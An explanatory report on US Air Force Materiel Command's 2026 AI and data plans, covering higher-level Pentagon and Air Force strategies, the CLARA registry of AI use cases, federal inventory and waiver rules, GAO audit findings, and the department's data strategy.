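# Air Force Materiel Command's 2026 Strategy for AI and Data

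## What is Air Force Materiel Command, and whose AI policy does it follow?

In November 2026, Air Force Materiel Command (AFMC), the organisation that develops, buys, tests and maintains the US Air Force's equipment, published a strategy and implementation plan for adopting AI, managing its data and training its workforce. The plan calls for registering AI use cases in CLARA, a central platform. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Air Force's parent department meant to use CLARA to monitor the progress and cost of its AI projects and spot duplicates.

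An AI use case is a specific situation in which people use an AI system for a stated purpose. A chatbot that drafts letters in one office and summarises contracts in another has two use cases. A strategy sets out aims and the reasons for them. An implementation plan turns those aims into tasks, ideally each with an owner, a deadline and a measure of success, so that an outsider can later check whether anyone did the work.

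### The command and its six centres

The Air Force divides itself into major commands, large organisations that each have their own commander and mission. Air Force Materiel Command (AFMC) equips the others. It dates from 1 July 1992 and has its headquarters at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. It is responsible for weapon systems from the laboratory through purchase, testing and decades of repair, and for storing retired aircraft at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. According to its fact sheet, updated in June 2026, AFMC has nearly 89,000 military and civilian employees at 190 locations and hosts eight bases. Since 2022 it has also performed some of a major command's duties for Air Force personnel assigned to the Space Force, the separate service for operations in space.

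The command manages $81 billion a year in budget authority, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *Hurry confirmed to serve as AFMC commander*. Budget authority is legal permission to commit money. A headline on the command's website gives a slightly higher figure, $82.9 billion, for "execution" in fiscal year 2025, meaning the money it actually used.

Lieutenant General Linda Hurry has led the command since July 2025. She was interim commander after General Duke Richardson retired, then confirmed commander from 30 January 2026. She was still commander on 27 August 2026, when she presided over the ceremony described in Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Lt. Gen. Voorheis assumes command of AFLCMC* (2026). Her career has been in logistics and maintenance, and before joining AFMC she was the Air Force's director of logistics at the Pentagon.

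Six centres do the command's work. The staff numbers below come from the June fact sheet.

| Centre | Headquarters | Work | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Wright-Patterson, Ohio | Research and prototypes for air, space and cyber | More than 11,000 |
| Air Force Life Cycle Management Center | Wright-Patterson, Ohio | Buying and managing aircraft, engines, munitions and electronic systems | Nearly 21,000 |
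| Air Force Test Center | Edwards, California | Testing aircraft, weapons and software | Nearly 20,000 |
| Air Force Sustainment Center | Tinker, Oklahoma | Depot repair, supply chains and software upkeep | About 40,000 |
| Air Force Installation and Mission Support Center | San Antonio, Texas | Running bases, from civil engineering to security | More than 3,000 |
| Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center | Kirtland, New Mexico | Nuclear weapons, missiles and their communications | More than 2,300 |

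These figures add up to roughly 97,000, about 8,000 more than the command's own total. The fact sheet doesn't include an explanation for the difference. Some centres may count contractors or other people whom the headquarters leaves out, so the figures are better for comparing the centres' sizes than as exact headcounts.

Judging by size, AI could change the most jobs at the Sustainment Center, which is by far the largest centre. Its staff maintain and repair the F-35 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Minuteman III missile, among many others, and run the supply chains that feed the repair lines. They would be the ones using a tool that predicts which part will fail next or how many spares to order. The Research Laboratory is more likely to invent AI than to buy it. For the rest of the Air Force, the Life Cycle Management Center buys systems that contain AI, and the Test Center has to find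 out whether those systems work.

AI policy therefore applies to AFMC both as a large employer whose staff use AI tools and as the supplier through which the Air Force will get much of its AI.

### Who decides what

AFMC writes its AI policy within limits set by higher levels of government. It is part of the Department of the Air Force, the military department that contains both the Air Force and the Space Force. That department is part of the Department of War, the name the US government now uses for the Department of Defense. (Documents use different names depending on their date, and "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.) The White House adds rules and plans for the whole government.

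An instruction from another major command shows how many layers that makes. Air Combat Command, which provides the Air Force's combat forces, lists at the head of its 31-page rules on data and AI the higher policies that they carry out:

- an Air Force instruction on sharing and looking after data;
- the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026;
- the Pentagon's data, analytics and AI adoption strategy of 2023;
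- a memorandum on federal use of AI from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office;
- a framework for managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory.

Air Combat Command adds that its rules are consistent with *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025.

The only item on that list from the Air Force itself concerns data. The Department of the Air Force's AI strategy, released in April 2026, is missing, perhaps only because Air Combat Command drafted its instruction earlier. Either way, a major command can take its direction on AI straight from the Pentagon as well as through its parent department, so the policy at each level doesn't simply restate the policy above it.

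The Pentagon sets the overall direction for AI, chooses which projects come first and can waive many of its own rules. The Department of the Air Force decides on shared computing infrastructure, technical standards, security requirements and basic training. Its chief data and AI officer (Susan Davenport in April 2026) leads most of that work. The Pentagon has an equivalent official, the chief digital and AI officer. Commands and units below the department decide which of their tasks AI should help with, supply the data and the people, and write local rules.

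They also have considerable say in how to pay for it. In August 2026, Air Education and Training Command, another major command, which recruits and trains the force, announced in its *AETC IT, Data & AI Strategic Guidance 2026* (2026) that it would fund new systems itself by getting rid of redundant ones. AFMC's November publication is one of several that major commands have produced under the same higher-level policies.

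### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* is dated 9 January 2026. It follows two earlier Pentagon policies that the Department of the Air Force still lists on its website. The first is a 2021 memorandum on responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems trustworthy and consistent with its ethical principles. The second, the 2023 adoption strategy, combined earlier guidance on data, analytics and AI to help leaders and troops make quick, well-informed decisions.

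By 2026 the emphasis had shifted to speed. In April the Department of the Air Force announced its own data and AI strategies in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, and aligned them with the January strategy. It linked their execution to "Speed Wins", a priority of the Secretary of War, and promised an "unrelenting pace" in getting AI to the people who would use it.

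Two Pentagon mechanisms help put that slogan into practice. The first is a set of "pace-setting projects" that run across the whole Department of War. The Department of the Air Force has committed to directing its own AI work first towards supporting these projects, and then towards "fast-follow" efforts that spread whatever succeeds. This limits the freedom of everyone lower in the chain of command, because an AI project unconnected to a Pentagon priority starts at a disadvantage when money or computing power is short.

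The other is the Barrier Removal Board, a Pentagon body that can waive requirements not set by statute. Such a board could help because large bureaucracies accumulate reviews and approvals, many of them written for hardware that changed once a decade, and a software team can lose months to a form that no law requires. But some useful safeguards aren't in statute either. The Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI took the form of a memorandum, so the board could apparently waive it, except where a statute requires the same thing. How much this matters depends on what the board waives.

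### The Department of the Air Force's strategy of April 2026

AFMC's own policy sits directly below the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which the department released on 20 April with a companion data strategy. The AI strategy's stated vision is an "AI-first force". In a foreword, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink calls for moving from deliberate experimentation to use across the whole organisation, and tells every leader to champion it. The reason given for the urgency is that threats have become too fast, too numerous and too complex for people to manage alone, while rivals spend heavily to close the gap.

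The department names five mission areas in which it wants AI to help:

- making better and faster decisions in combat operations;
- keeping equipment ready and supplied;
- taking over office work and assisting staff with everyday tasks;
- training, education and simulation;
- research, development and modernisation.

The strategy does not mention AFMC, but its second and fifth areas come close to describing the command's job. The other areas cover the command's base managers, trainers and clerks.

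The strategy has five "strategic imperatives". The first is to "unleash the power of data" by letting the units that know the data manage it under common governance. The second is to build an AI-first culture, with a framework of AI skills for staff. The third is to provide approved common pipelines for developing, testing and deploying AI models, so that each unit doesn't have to build its own. The fourth is to reform slow processes, including the cycle for updating software, so that prototypes become working tools. The fifth is to "modernize assurance for an AI-paced world", using security and validation methods that keep up with the technology and with attacks aimed specifically at AI.

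The department relies on five "building blocks" to carry these out. It divides the work on each between its central offices and "mission owners", the people responsible for a particular function or operation.

| Building block | Central offices | Mission owners |
|---|---|---|
| Data, technology and infrastructure | Collect requirements for shared AI infrastructure and take them through budgeting and purchase | Identify the datasets that matter most and prepare them for AI |
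| Talent and workforce | Set up tiered training, from basic AI literacy to managing AI agents | Release staff for training and give them realistic chances to experiment |
| Partnerships and ecosystem | Open routes for buying AI and set security requirements | Find commercial technology worth adapting, and give suppliers clear requirements |
| Change management and process re-engineering | Develop a standard method for redesigning work around AI | Choose the processes to redesign and report how the changes turn out |
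| AI governance and oversight | Run the governance framework and remove obstacles | Deliver capability quickly and report bureaucratic friction |

A department spokesperson called this a "federated approach" in GovCIO Media's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*. As the table shows, the centre supplies the common parts, with units contributing their knowledge of the work.

The department makes its fullest case for the arrangement in its discussion of staff. It calls the idea that AI belongs with the IT department a misperception, and argues that software will solve the wrong problem unless the team includes people who understand the business process. This is a substantial demand for a command like AFMC, because tens of thousands of mechanics, engineers, buyers and supply planners have the relevant knowledge. *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce*, from the Air Force Life Cycle Management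 Center, covers the department's separate plan to train such people and build careers for AI specialists.

Under the strategy's guiding principles, the department will favour suppliers whose AI models it can use "for any lawful purpose", so that the limits are set by US law and not by a company's own policy. This rule could matter a great deal to AFMC's buyers. The department will also favour partnerships with the frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. The two preferences can conflict, since a laboratory may have the best model but forbid some military uses of it. The argument for the rule is that elected lawmakers, not a supplier's lawyers, should decide what the armed forces may do. The argument against it is that a supplier's restrictions are one more check on use, sometimes written by the people who know best where the model fails. The department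 doesn't say how much quality it would give up to avoid such restrictions.

In its partnerships block, the strategy promises to keep track of all AI development across the department. The department has a registry for this, called CLARA, but the strategy doesn't mention it.

### Removing barriers, and who handles the risk

Under the strategy, the department's existing Data and AI Board is to move "from a posture of risk management to a mandate of aggressive barrier removal". The only body with "barrier removal" in its name belongs to the Pentagon.

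Obstacles are supposed to be escalated in steps. For example, if a local approval rule is holding up a working AI tool at a repair depot, the team reports the problem to the department's Data and AI Center for Excellence, which tries to settle it. If the problem involves several offices or lies in the system itself, the centre passes it to the Data and AI Board and its supporting group. If they cannot settle it, it can go to the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the rule.

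AI projects must still obey federal statutes. The department lists several, including the Clinger-Cohen Act on government IT purchases, the Privacy Act, the federal law on information security, and Section 508, which requires technology to be accessible to people with disabilities. It also lists records management and interoperability standards. It promises to challenge any older requirement that is not set by law and adds no direct value for warfighters.

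The strategy's aim for testing is "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist that delays deployment". Testers are to assess capability, safety and resistance to cyberattack continuously, with rigour matched to the risk of the mission. This especially affects AFMC, whose Test Center does much of the Air Force's developmental testing. The approach makes sense because a model updated every few weeks will change before a test campaign designed for an airframe is finished, and testing it once before fielding provides little evidence about the version in use a year later. But the strategy sets no threshold for "sufficient", so testers have to use their judgement. A tester under orders to move "at the speed of war" may judge the same system differently from one with no deadline.

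It is less clear who now manages risk. The department has told the board that used to do so to spend its effort on removing barriers, and it has named no successor for the old role. The fifth imperative still covers assurance. The chief information security officer is responsible for cybersecurity, and the testers are responsible for performance and safety. The department aligns its strategy with four documents, which include the 2023 adoption strategy and the January 2026 one but not the 2021 memorandum on responsible AI. This omission does not repeal the memorandum, which the department still lists on its website, but a programme manager who reads only the new strategy will find much more about moving quickly than about when to stop.

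### The missing half

The department describes its strategy as the "what" and the "why" of adopting AI, and promises an implementation plan to supply the "how". The strategy has no deadlines, budget or numerical targets, and leaves to that plan nearly all the details an outsider would need to hold anyone to account. Mission owners may make decisions "within their designated scope", but later guidance is to provide the tables of who may decide what and the rules for handing a system from one owner to the next.

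In April the department called the implementation plan "forthcoming" and gave no date. A list of AI news kept by Air Force Materiel Command includes the release of the two strategies that month but no implementation plan up to the end of July 2026. The list is selective, so this is weak evidence that the plan had not come out, and it is unclear whether it has come out since. The strategy was already in use by June, when the same list included an item on Kessel Run, an Air Force software organisation whose leaders had taken up hands-on work with AI in line with the department's strategy. Units that act before the department settles its tables of authority have to decide for themselves who can approve what.

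## What did the command publish in November 2026?

A short search found neither the plan nor an announcement of it, though AFMC may well have made both public. Even the plan's basic outline, including the CLARA requirement, is unconfirmed. Its exact title, date, signatory, length and the period it covers are unknown, as are its stated reasons, its goals, and the tasks, offices, deadlines, measures and funding attached to those goals.

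If the outline is right, AFMC published its aims and tasks together, whereas the Department of the Air Force left the tasks for later. Registering AI use cases is the only specific task in the outline. A supply planner at a repair depot who has used an AI forecasting tool for two years would need to know whether the rule covers tools already in use, whether she or her supervisor has to register hers, and by when. Without a deadline, a centre that had registered nothing could say it was on schedule. A measure of success is harder to set than a deadline, because a count of registered use cases means little without an estimate of how many exist. It isn't known whether the plan covers any of this.

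### How binding is such a plan?

An Air Force instruction is binding on the people it covers. Air Combat Command issued one on data and AI on 27 May 2026, marked it as mandatory, and described its contents as "prescriptive guidance". The instruction also names the office responsible for it. A strategy usually sets a direction and leaves more choices to the leaders who carry it out.

Some documents fall in between, such as the guidance that Air Education and Training Command published in August. It is not an instruction, but Lieutenant General Clark Quinn, the head of that command, signed it. It tells leaders at every level, from wing commanders to instructors, to overcome cultural resistance and enforce the consolidation of systems. A wing commander who ignored it would be ignoring his superior's stated wishes. Still, it would be hard to prove that anyone had failed to "overcome cultural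 resistance", though much easier to show that a unit had kept a redundant system running.

AFMC's plan could fall anywhere in this range, depending on who signed it and how it words the tasks. If the commander signed it and it assigns work to the six centres by name, their leaders could not easily refuse. If a headquarters office issued it as advice, a centre short of staff could put the work off. AFMC could also write the registration rule into an instruction of its own, which would make the rule binding on its staff. Suppliers' duties come from their contracts instead.

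### The command's earlier steps

AFMC had worked on AI policy for more than two years before November 2026, mostly through meetings and courses. In February 2024, an article on the command's website linked AI to its digital transformation, an effort to speed up its work with modern software and data. Later that month, the command's Installation and Mission Support Center, which runs bases, held a two-day AI forum at the University of Texas at San Antonio for more than 120 people from industry, universities and government.

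Training for particular jobs followed in early 2025. The Air Force's Test Pilot School ran a course on AI and emerging technologies with Stanford University and Silicon Valley partners to prepare future leaders of military testing. Hawkins's *Tailoring Generative AI* described a broader effort led by the Air Force Research Laboratory to teach staff to use generative AI, which produces text and other material on request. The laboratory tailored the training to each person's role.

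The earlier step closest to planning was a workshop the command held with industry in May 2025. It was part of Digital Materiel Management, the command's programme for developing and maintaining equipment using shared digital data. According to the command's news summary, the participants turned shared ambitions for AI into "actionable strategies". The summary doesn't name the strategies or anyone responsible for them, so it doesn't show whether the November plan includes them.

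By the summer of 2026, staff at at least one base were showing plenty of interest in AI. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center reported that an AI workshop on 23 July at Tinker Air Force Base, home of the Sustainment Center, filled every seat, and latecomers stood along the walls to take notes.

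## What is the CLARA registry, and what does registering an AI use case achieve?

The Department of the Air Force's chief information office announced CLARA in a LinkedIn post in late August 2024. DefenseScoop dated the post to Monday 26 August, the same day that Venice Goodwine, then the department's chief information officer, described the tool in a keynote speech at a departmental IT conference. MeriTalk, a trade publication, dated the announcement to Tuesday. The capital letters suggest an acronym, but neither report expands it. Federal News Network wrote the name as "Clara" when quoting Goodwine's speech.

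The office called CLARA "a centralized platform for sharing information, tracking progress, and fostering collaboration" in the post, which CDO Magazine's *US Department of the Air Force Launches New Platform* (2024) reproduced in part. Users open it from the AI Exchange App Store, a departmental site that at the time also offered NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot. They need a common access card, the identity card that the US military issues to its troops, civilian employees and some contractors, so reporters and companies without one can't look up projects. Assuming that every cardholder can see every entry, an engineer at one base can look up a project at another.

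Goodwine told the conference that Congress had required an AI inventory so that the department could report how much it spends on AI. She also wanted to track "time back on mission", meaning the working hours that AI frees for airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force). An office can usually find its spending in contracts and invoices, but it can show hours saved only if someone measured how long the job took before AI was used.

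### Who registers what

The details of AFMC's own registration rule are unknown, but its staff probably had to register their AI before the command's November 2026 plan told them to. On 6 November 2024 the department's chief information office issued a memorandum, *Establishing Policy to Enable Compliance with Federal Artificial Intelligence Registration Guidance*, which Air Combat Command cites as the authority for its own registration rule. If the memorandum covers the whole department, the duty has applied to AFMC's staff since late 2024.

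Air Combat Command's instruction of May 2026 gives the steps in more detail. It binds that command and not AFMC, but both belong to the same department and report to the same chief data and AI officer. It divides the work as follows:

- An AI steward, whom the unit's commander appoints to look after its AI, identifies who owns the model and how the unit will keep it running.
- The steward makes sure the model is in the department's repository and checks that the entry includes the information the Pentagon requires.
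- Commanders and headquarters staff enforce the registration of every use case and every model, using the official repository for each.
- The command AI officer, who deals with the department on AI governance, ensures that all this follows Pentagon guidance and happens on the department's own platforms.

These paragraphs refer to "official DAF AI repositories" without naming CLARA, which is presumably the repository for use cases. Models for intelligence work go into a separate repository under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, because even a list of them could reveal secrets. The instruction also excludes tests of suppliers' products that a unit is still considering, so a squadron could try out a commercial tool without registering it under this rule.

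It makes sense to list models and use cases separately because many offices may use the same model. If the supplier withdrew that model, or a tester found a serious flaw in it, the department could quickly find the offices that relied on it only if each use case were linked to its model.

Under Air Combat Command's rule, registration looks like a record rather than a condition of approval. The rule sets no deadline and doesn't require units to get anyone's consent before using a tool. Commanders must enforce "registration and processing compliance", and "processing" might include a review, but the instruction doesn't define the word. Permission to run software normally comes through an authorisation to operate, a formal decision that a system is secure enough for a government network. The federal inventory form for civilian agencies has a field for whether a use case has such an authorisation,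 which implies that approval and registration are separate steps.

Registering a tool takes a unit some time and mostly benefits other people, so busy offices have a reason to put it off. AFMC could go further and refuse funding or network access to unregistered tools. That would probably make the list more complete than reminders would, since people register promptly when their work depends on it. But it would also add an approval step while the Department of the Air Force is trying to remove them.

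### One entry, worked through

CLARA's form is behind the card login. The best public guide to what such a registry needs is the list of fields in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote for civilian agencies. The example entry below, based mainly on those fields, is for an imaginary tool that drafts flight-test documents at AFMC's Test Center.

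| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Drafting of flight-test documents |
| Owner | A test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base, with the lead test engineer as contact |
| Purpose | Engineers spend days on each test plan, much of it retyping passages from earlier plans |
| Expected benefit | More of the engineers' time for analysing results |
| Output | First drafts of test plans and safety reviews, for an engineer to correct and sign |
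| Data | Unclassified test plans and reports from the past ten years |
| Model and supplier | A commercial language model under contract, with its version number |
| Authorisation to operate | Yes, through the approved system that hosts the tool |
| Personal information | Names of test crews and engineers |
| Risk | Not high-impact, provided that an engineer checks every safety limit |
| Status | Pilot, since March 2026 |

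OMB's scheme has four values for the status field. A use case is in pre-deployment while an agency is developing or buying the AI, a pilot while it runs in a limited test, deployed once staff use it for real work, and retired once the agency discontinues it. A retired use case stays on the list for one more year, and its identification number is never reused.

The risk field is harder to fill in because the risk can depend on how people use the tool. Under federal policy, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, for example, people's rights, health or safety. A squadron might register a tool for drafting flight-test plans as "not high-impact". The plans contain speed and altitude limits that protect the crew. While an engineer checks each limit against the original source, the engineer is making the safety decision. If the engineer gets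 used to good drafts and starts signing without checking, the tool's output becomes the basis for that decision, and the entry is no longer accurate.

A civilian agency might not write a separate entry for this tool. OMB lists 20 common uses of commercial AI that agencies may report collectively, including generating first drafts of documents, and only a high-impact use would still need its own entry. Grouping is sensible for an annual report to the White House, which doesn't need an entry for every office that drafts memos with a chatbot. But a second test squadron that wanted to borrow the tool would need to know what data it uses, who supplies it and whom to call, and a grouped entry would omit those details. If AFMC wants people to reuse each other's work, CLARA needs more detail than federal reporting does.

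OMB's list also has no field for cost, model version, or how well the system performs. For deployed high-impact uses, it adds a multiple-choice question about whether the agency tested the system beforehand, but an agency could truthfully choose "yes" even if the system did badly. To track spending and hours saved, as Goodwine wanted, CLARA would have to collect information that the federal form leaves out.

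### What federal rules require of the Pentagon

The federal inventory is based on an executive order of December 2020, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and an OMB memorandum of April 2025. Under these rules, civilian agencies had to send OMB their latest inventories by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. OMB told them to include a use case when in doubt, whether they had built or bought the AI.

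The Pentagon is exempt from both filing and publishing a list of its AI use cases. The office of its chief digital and AI officer (CDAO) cited the exemption in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024). The office also promised there to identify use cases that might affect people's rights or safety, and to make sure each followed the risk-management practices in an earlier OMB memorandum. It could hardly do that without an internal list of the Pentagon's AI uses, so the Pentagon has good reason to keep one.

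The Pentagon must report waivers. An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the minimum risk-management practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably delay critical work. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. OMB also told agencies, including the Pentagon, to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification by 3 April 2026. If a use case can't be made public, the agency must still publish how many use cases have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. An outsider could therefore learn that the Pentagon had waived a safeguard for some system without seeing a list of the systems that needed it.

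The inventory rules in the 2022 act don't bind Goodwine's department, so the demand from Congress that she mentioned must be a different one. She didn't name it, but it may be one from December 2020, when the statement accompanying the next year's spending law directed the Pentagon to give the defence committees an inventory of all its AI activities within 120 days, with the funding and partners of each. The order reflected a worry that the Pentagon's many AI programmes were poorly coordinated, which is close to the problem CLARA is supposed to solve.

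### Testing the benefits against the record

A registry is supposed to reduce duplication, increase reuse and improve oversight. For example, a depot about to buy a forecasting tool would search CLARA, find that another depot already had one, and ask to share it. This works only if the first depot searches before signing a contract, and if the other depot has registered the tool, described it in words the first would think to search for, and kept the entry up to date. The department doesn't appear to have published any figures on purchases that CLARA prevented or tools that spread because of it.

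The Pentagon's first serious attempt at an AI inventory was little help in finding duplicate projects. In April 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then led the Pentagon's work on AI, gave Congress a list of 685 budget entries that included AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The center had built the list from budget documents, which had no separate line for AI, so officials could not work out the total AI budget or tell which projects addressed similar problems.

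It was also incomplete. Officials left out classified work and anything funded from the operations and maintenance budget, which pays for the day-to-day running of the armed forces, because they had not yet converted all the relevant documents into machine-readable form. They could not estimate how much they had missed. The budget omission matters a lot for a command like AFMC, because an office that paid for an AI subscription from that budget would not have appeared.

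The list contained 80 Air Force projects and 215 Navy projects, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). That gap may be due as much to how each service wrote up its budget as to how much AI it had.

Definitions were also a problem. GAO surveyed 39 organisations across the Pentagon and found no consistent definition of AI and no common method for identifying, tracking and reporting it. AI is often one component of a larger system, such as a radar or a maintenance system, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the whole system counts. The Pentagon has since addressed some of this. It issued a common vocabulary for data and AI in September 2023 and later gave OMB a plan for capturing its AI investments. GAO had recommended both steps and closed the recommendations as implemented, but that does not show that the inventory is now complete.

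In a related recommendation, which is still open, GAO called for guidance on the roles and responsibilities of the services and other Pentagon bodies that work together on AI. In August 2026 officials were still coordinating the guidance and expected to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO asked for it. Until then, it may be unclear who should step in when two services register similar tools.

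Reusing a tool takes more than knowing that it exists. A second buyer would also want to know what the first one paid, what went wrong, and what it would put in the contract next time. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies, and recommended that all four change their policies to require officials to collect such lessons systematically. CLARA might be able to hold these lessons once someone has recorded them.

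Registration is easier to justify for oversight, because auditors can't review a system they don't know exists. But it is a mistake to treat an entry as evidence about the system. The Department of Homeland Security reviews use cases before adding them to its inventory, but it doesn't confirm that they are AI, according to a GAO finding in OrangeSlices' *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. GAO then examined one of the listed systems, a cybersecurity tool that detects personal information, against 11 practices for accountable AI. The department had fully implemented four, implemented five to varying degrees, and not implemented the other two.

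Entries can also arrive late or describe systems no longer in use. FedScoop reported GAO's finding that the Small Business Administration took years to publish the inventory required by the 2022 act, although it had used machine learning since at least 2021 to catch fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had discontinued that tool by the time GAO reported. The public list did not show the system while it was checking loans.

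A military registry could go out of date even faster. In the illustration above, the supplier might replace the language model several times during the pilot, and a new version might be better at prose but worse at copying numbers. Unless the squadron updates the entry each time, the registry will describe a tool that the engineers no longer use. Air Combat Command requires its units to assess their data and AI once a year, and they could correct old entries then. But AI tools can change a lot within a year, so it would work better to require owners to update an entry whenever the model, data or purpose changes.

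### The Pentagon's 378 and Veterans Affairs' 367

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) cites officials in the CDAO's office as saying that the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. The 2021 figure of 685 counted budget entries, so the lower number doesn't show that the Pentagon's AI has shrunk. One budget entry can pay for several use cases, and a use case that costs almost nothing may have no entry of its own.

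Even so, 378 looks very low for the entire Pentagon. If only one in 200 of AFMC's nearly 89,000 employees had a distinct use of their own, the command alone would exceed that total. The Pentagon probably counts much more strictly, perhaps grouping everyday uses as OMB allows civilian agencies to do, and many entries are probably missing too. The figure includes only reported uses, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI the armed forces have.

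The Department of Veterans Affairs reported almost as many. Its latest public inventory lists 367 use cases, 215 of which the department classed as high-impact (Oliverio, 2026, *VA uses hundreds of AI systems*). They support work such as medical appointments, disability claims and record-keeping. Veterans Affairs is a large department, but it has no fleets, air wings or weapons laboratories, and it is hard to believe that the Pentagon has only 11 more uses for AI. The Veterans Affairs list may well be more complete because a civilian department has to answer to OMB and the public for what it leaves out.

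Totals for civilian agencies are also hard to interpret. In an earlier review, GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned use cases, and that the other three had reported none. A count that includes plans rises when an agency plans more projects, whether or not it builds them. OMB's current rules also cover projects in development and recently retired ones, so a total doesn't necessarily show how many systems are running today.

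The greater difference between the two departments is that outsiders can inspect a civilian agency's inventory but not CLARA. OMB's rules require a civilian agency to post its inventory on its website as a downloadable, sortable file, in plain language where possible. For each deployed high-impact use, the inventory covers whether the agency tested the system, whether anyone reviewed it independently, whether operators receive training, and whether a person affected by a decision can appeal. The agency may withhold entries or details that the law protects from disclosure, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. A veterans' group can use the file to find high-impact systems that lack an independent review and ask the agency why.

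The people affected by an AI use case may not read the published inventory. Oliverio interviewed Markus Williams, a Navy veteran whose nurse asked whether his doctor could use AI to help with notes during an appointment. He refused, partly because he didn't really know how it would be used. He might have found the answer in the inventory, but patients are unlikely to look for a spreadsheet during an appointment. Veterans Affairs has also told GAO that it has difficulty complying with federal AI policies and finding enough technical resources and money.

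The Pentagon has good reasons to publish less. A full list of the AI that AFMC uses to maintain bombers and missiles would help a foreign intelligence service decide what to attack, and many individually harmless entries could together reveal something sensitive. That argument is much weaker for tools that sort help-desk tickets or transcribe meetings. Even if AFMC never released an entry, it could publish how many use cases each of its six centres had registered and what share had been updated in the past year. Outsiders could then see, for example, whether the Sustainment Center, the largest of the six, had registered hundreds of use cases or only a few.

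## How is the command's data to be made fit for AI?

AFMC's November 2026 plan covers data management, but its specific requirements for data are unknown. AFMC's staff must already follow a higher-level policy, the *Data Strategy* that the Department of the Air Force (2026) released in April 2026. It applies to all the department's military and civilian staff, and to contractors whose contracts bind them to its rules. It covers data of every kind and classification, except what the intelligence agencies own. AFMC's plan may repeat the strategy's requirements, add deadlines or go further.

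### What the department thinks is wrong

The department says most of its data is impossible to find or use because nobody has labelled or listed it properly. The missing labels, called metadata, would record what a file contains, where it came from, and who may see it. It also says that people who need data rely on central platforms, which often give them an incomplete extract built for a particular purpose. Offices also connect systems directly to one another, which the department says causes delays, needless copies and security worries.

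Other faults have more to do with people. Staff mistype entries, which especially damages personnel records. Attractive charts get more attention than the numbers behind them. There are too few data architects and engineers, and the guidance is so long and changes so often that practitioners can't keep up.

The department finds that people buying new systems don't know enough about its data standards, starting when they write the requirements. This applies especially to AFMC, because its Life Cycle Management Center buys much of the Air Force's equipment. If the center orders a maintenance system with no standard way to share its records, AFMC's Sustainment Center could spend decades working around the omission.

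### Three pillars without numbers

The department groups the results it wants under three "pillars":

- **Discovery and accessibility.** It wants to cut the time it takes to share data between units, and to raise the percentage of data that authorised users can readily reach.
- **Trust and interoperability.** It wants data from different functions to work together, and a higher percentage of its data to have documented measures of quality.
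- **Data-centric decisions.** It wants people to use data more in every decision-making process.

The strategy is meant to guide the department into 2031, but it gives no starting figures, targets or dates for its data improvements. The department promises a phased approach with "clear milestones" but leaves them to be set later. It also lists among its current problems that it cannot measure data readiness, so it may not know what state its data is in now.

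Percentages could mislead here even if everyone reports them honestly. Suppose AFMC had documented the quality of 800 of its 1,000 known datasets, or 80%. If better cataloguing then revealed 3,000 more, the figure would fall to 20%, although nothing had got worse. A unit that searched hard for forgotten data would score below one that didn't. AFMC would do better to report the number of known datasets and the number with documented quality separately. The third pillar is even harder to measure, since people can consult more data and keep making the same mistakes.

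### The seven VAULTIS goals

The department judges data by the Pentagon's seven goals, abbreviated as VAULTIS. The examples in this table are imaginary and involve an engineer at a repair depot who would like to use vibration recordings from an engine test at Edwards Air Force Base.

| Goal | Example |
|---|---|
| Visible | The engineer searches for the engine type and learns that the recordings exist |
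| Accessible | She has permission, so she can download them without writing to the test squadron |
| Understandable | A note explains that the column "VIB2" is the rear bearing, in inches per second |
| Linked | The engine's serial number leads from the recording to its repair history |
| Trustworthy | She can see which sensor made the recording and what software filtered it afterwards |
| Interoperable | Her analysis program reads the file without any conversion by hand |
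| Secure | A contractor with no need for the recordings can't open them, or even find them |

The first goal, making data easy to find, conflicts with the last, keeping it secure. If a stranger can find a dataset, so can a spy with a stolen login, so the department limits discovery to people with a need to know. But the engineer may not be able to show that she needs the recordings until she knows they exist.

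Making the data trustworthy takes the most work. The department divides a dataset's history into provenance (where it came from), lineage (the systems it passed through and what each did to it) and pedigree (a judgement of how good the origin and handling were). A model's developers need all three, because a filter applied years ago can remove the vibration readings that come before a failure.

### The data mesh, the catalogue and the products

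To meet these goals, the department has chosen a data mesh, in which the units that know the data manage and publish it under common standards, instead of one central office holding it all. The department calls these units data domains, and each can choose its own infrastructure. A general or senior civilian, called the Domain Principal, leads each domain, represents it in departmental meetings and tries to get its data sources enough money and attention.

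The department's chief data and AI officer supplies a thin layer of shared technology. Its main part is a centrally funded catalogue, intended as the "single front door" for anyone looking for data. The catalogue collects descriptions of each domain's data, while the data itself stays where it is. It is meant to let people search by meaning as well as by keyword, so a search for "landing gear cracks" could turn up a file called "strut inspection findings".

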